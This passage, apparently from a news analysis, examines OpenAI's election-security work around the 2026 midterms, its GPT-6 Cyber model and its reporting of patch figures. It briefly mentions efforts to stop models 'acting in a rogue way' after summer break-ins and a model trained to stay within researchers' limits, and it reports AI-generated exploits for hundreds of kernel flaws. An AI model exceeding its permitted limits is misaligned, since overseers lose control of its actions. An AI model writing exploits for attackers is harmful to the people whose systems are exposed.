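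OpenAI's "war room", officially the Election Operations Center, brought together several of the company's teams to deal with problems quickly. WPXI, citing Politico, reported that it would stay active until all the votes had been counted. One of the aims Parks reported was to stop OpenAI's models from acting in a rogue way, which was hard to dismiss after the summer's break-ins.

Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, told Politico that the company had put "considerable effort" into informing voters, stopping misuse and supporting election defenders. Lawson said the center built on that work. But the published descriptions don't mention a phone line for county officials or a team to help offices under attack. The center might have noticed if hackers had used ChatGPT against an election office, but it could not have seen an attack that used other tools.

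Public attention was also mostly on information. On the eve of the vote, *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* (Dille, 2026) described companies under pressure because more Americans were turning to AI for information. The pressure was reasonable, since a chatbot that gives the wrong polling place can affect many voters at once, but it did little to encourage companies to explain what they were doing for the people who secure voting machines.

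### 3 November and after

Democrats won the midterms in a landslide, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). The result does not show whether anyone got into election systems, and it may take months to find out. After the 2016 election, the Department of Homeland Security took until September 2017 to tell 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted their systems.

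Even firm evidence that no cyberattack disrupted the election would be of little use in judging whether OpenAI's help made a difference. Attackers may not have tried, older defences may have stopped them, or paper ballots may have made voting machines a poor target. Crediting the tools would require evidence of a flaw that they found and that someone fixed before voting began.

OpenAI quickly moved on to other subjects. Before the vote, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) previewed the policy campaign OpenAI planned for the weeks afterwards. Its four themes were "speed limits" for the most powerful AI, data centres, economic opportunity and international cooperation; election security was not included. Two days after the election, OpenAI published its new policies on data centres.

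OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber that day, too late for the midterms and at first only to selected Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, which addresses the break-ins more directly than another identity check would.

The new model could still matter for the next election. OpenAI told Fortune that researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. According to Shao, this was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ordinary access to a computer could use such an exploit to take full control of it.

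Android is built on the Linux kernel, and Georgia's ImageCast X devices run a version of Android released in 2015. Some of the new flaws may not exist in software that old. But if AI can find hundreds of flaws in one of the world's most closely studied programs, a maker that needs months to certify a patch will struggle to keep up.

OpenAI can publish results without exposing anyone's secrets, as it did for Patch the Planet, its project with Trail of Bits and others to repair open-source software. Its website lists 65 projects, 1,885 possible flaws, 661 patches and 458 patches that the projects accepted. The last figure is the most informative because people outside OpenAI judged those patches worth using.

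OpenAI could report its election work in the same way, by stating how many of the roughly ten manufacturers and 50 states accepted the offer, how many flaws they confirmed, and how many fixes reached the machines or websites voters use before 3 November. The October update included none of these totals, though publishing them would not reveal to attackers where the flaws were.
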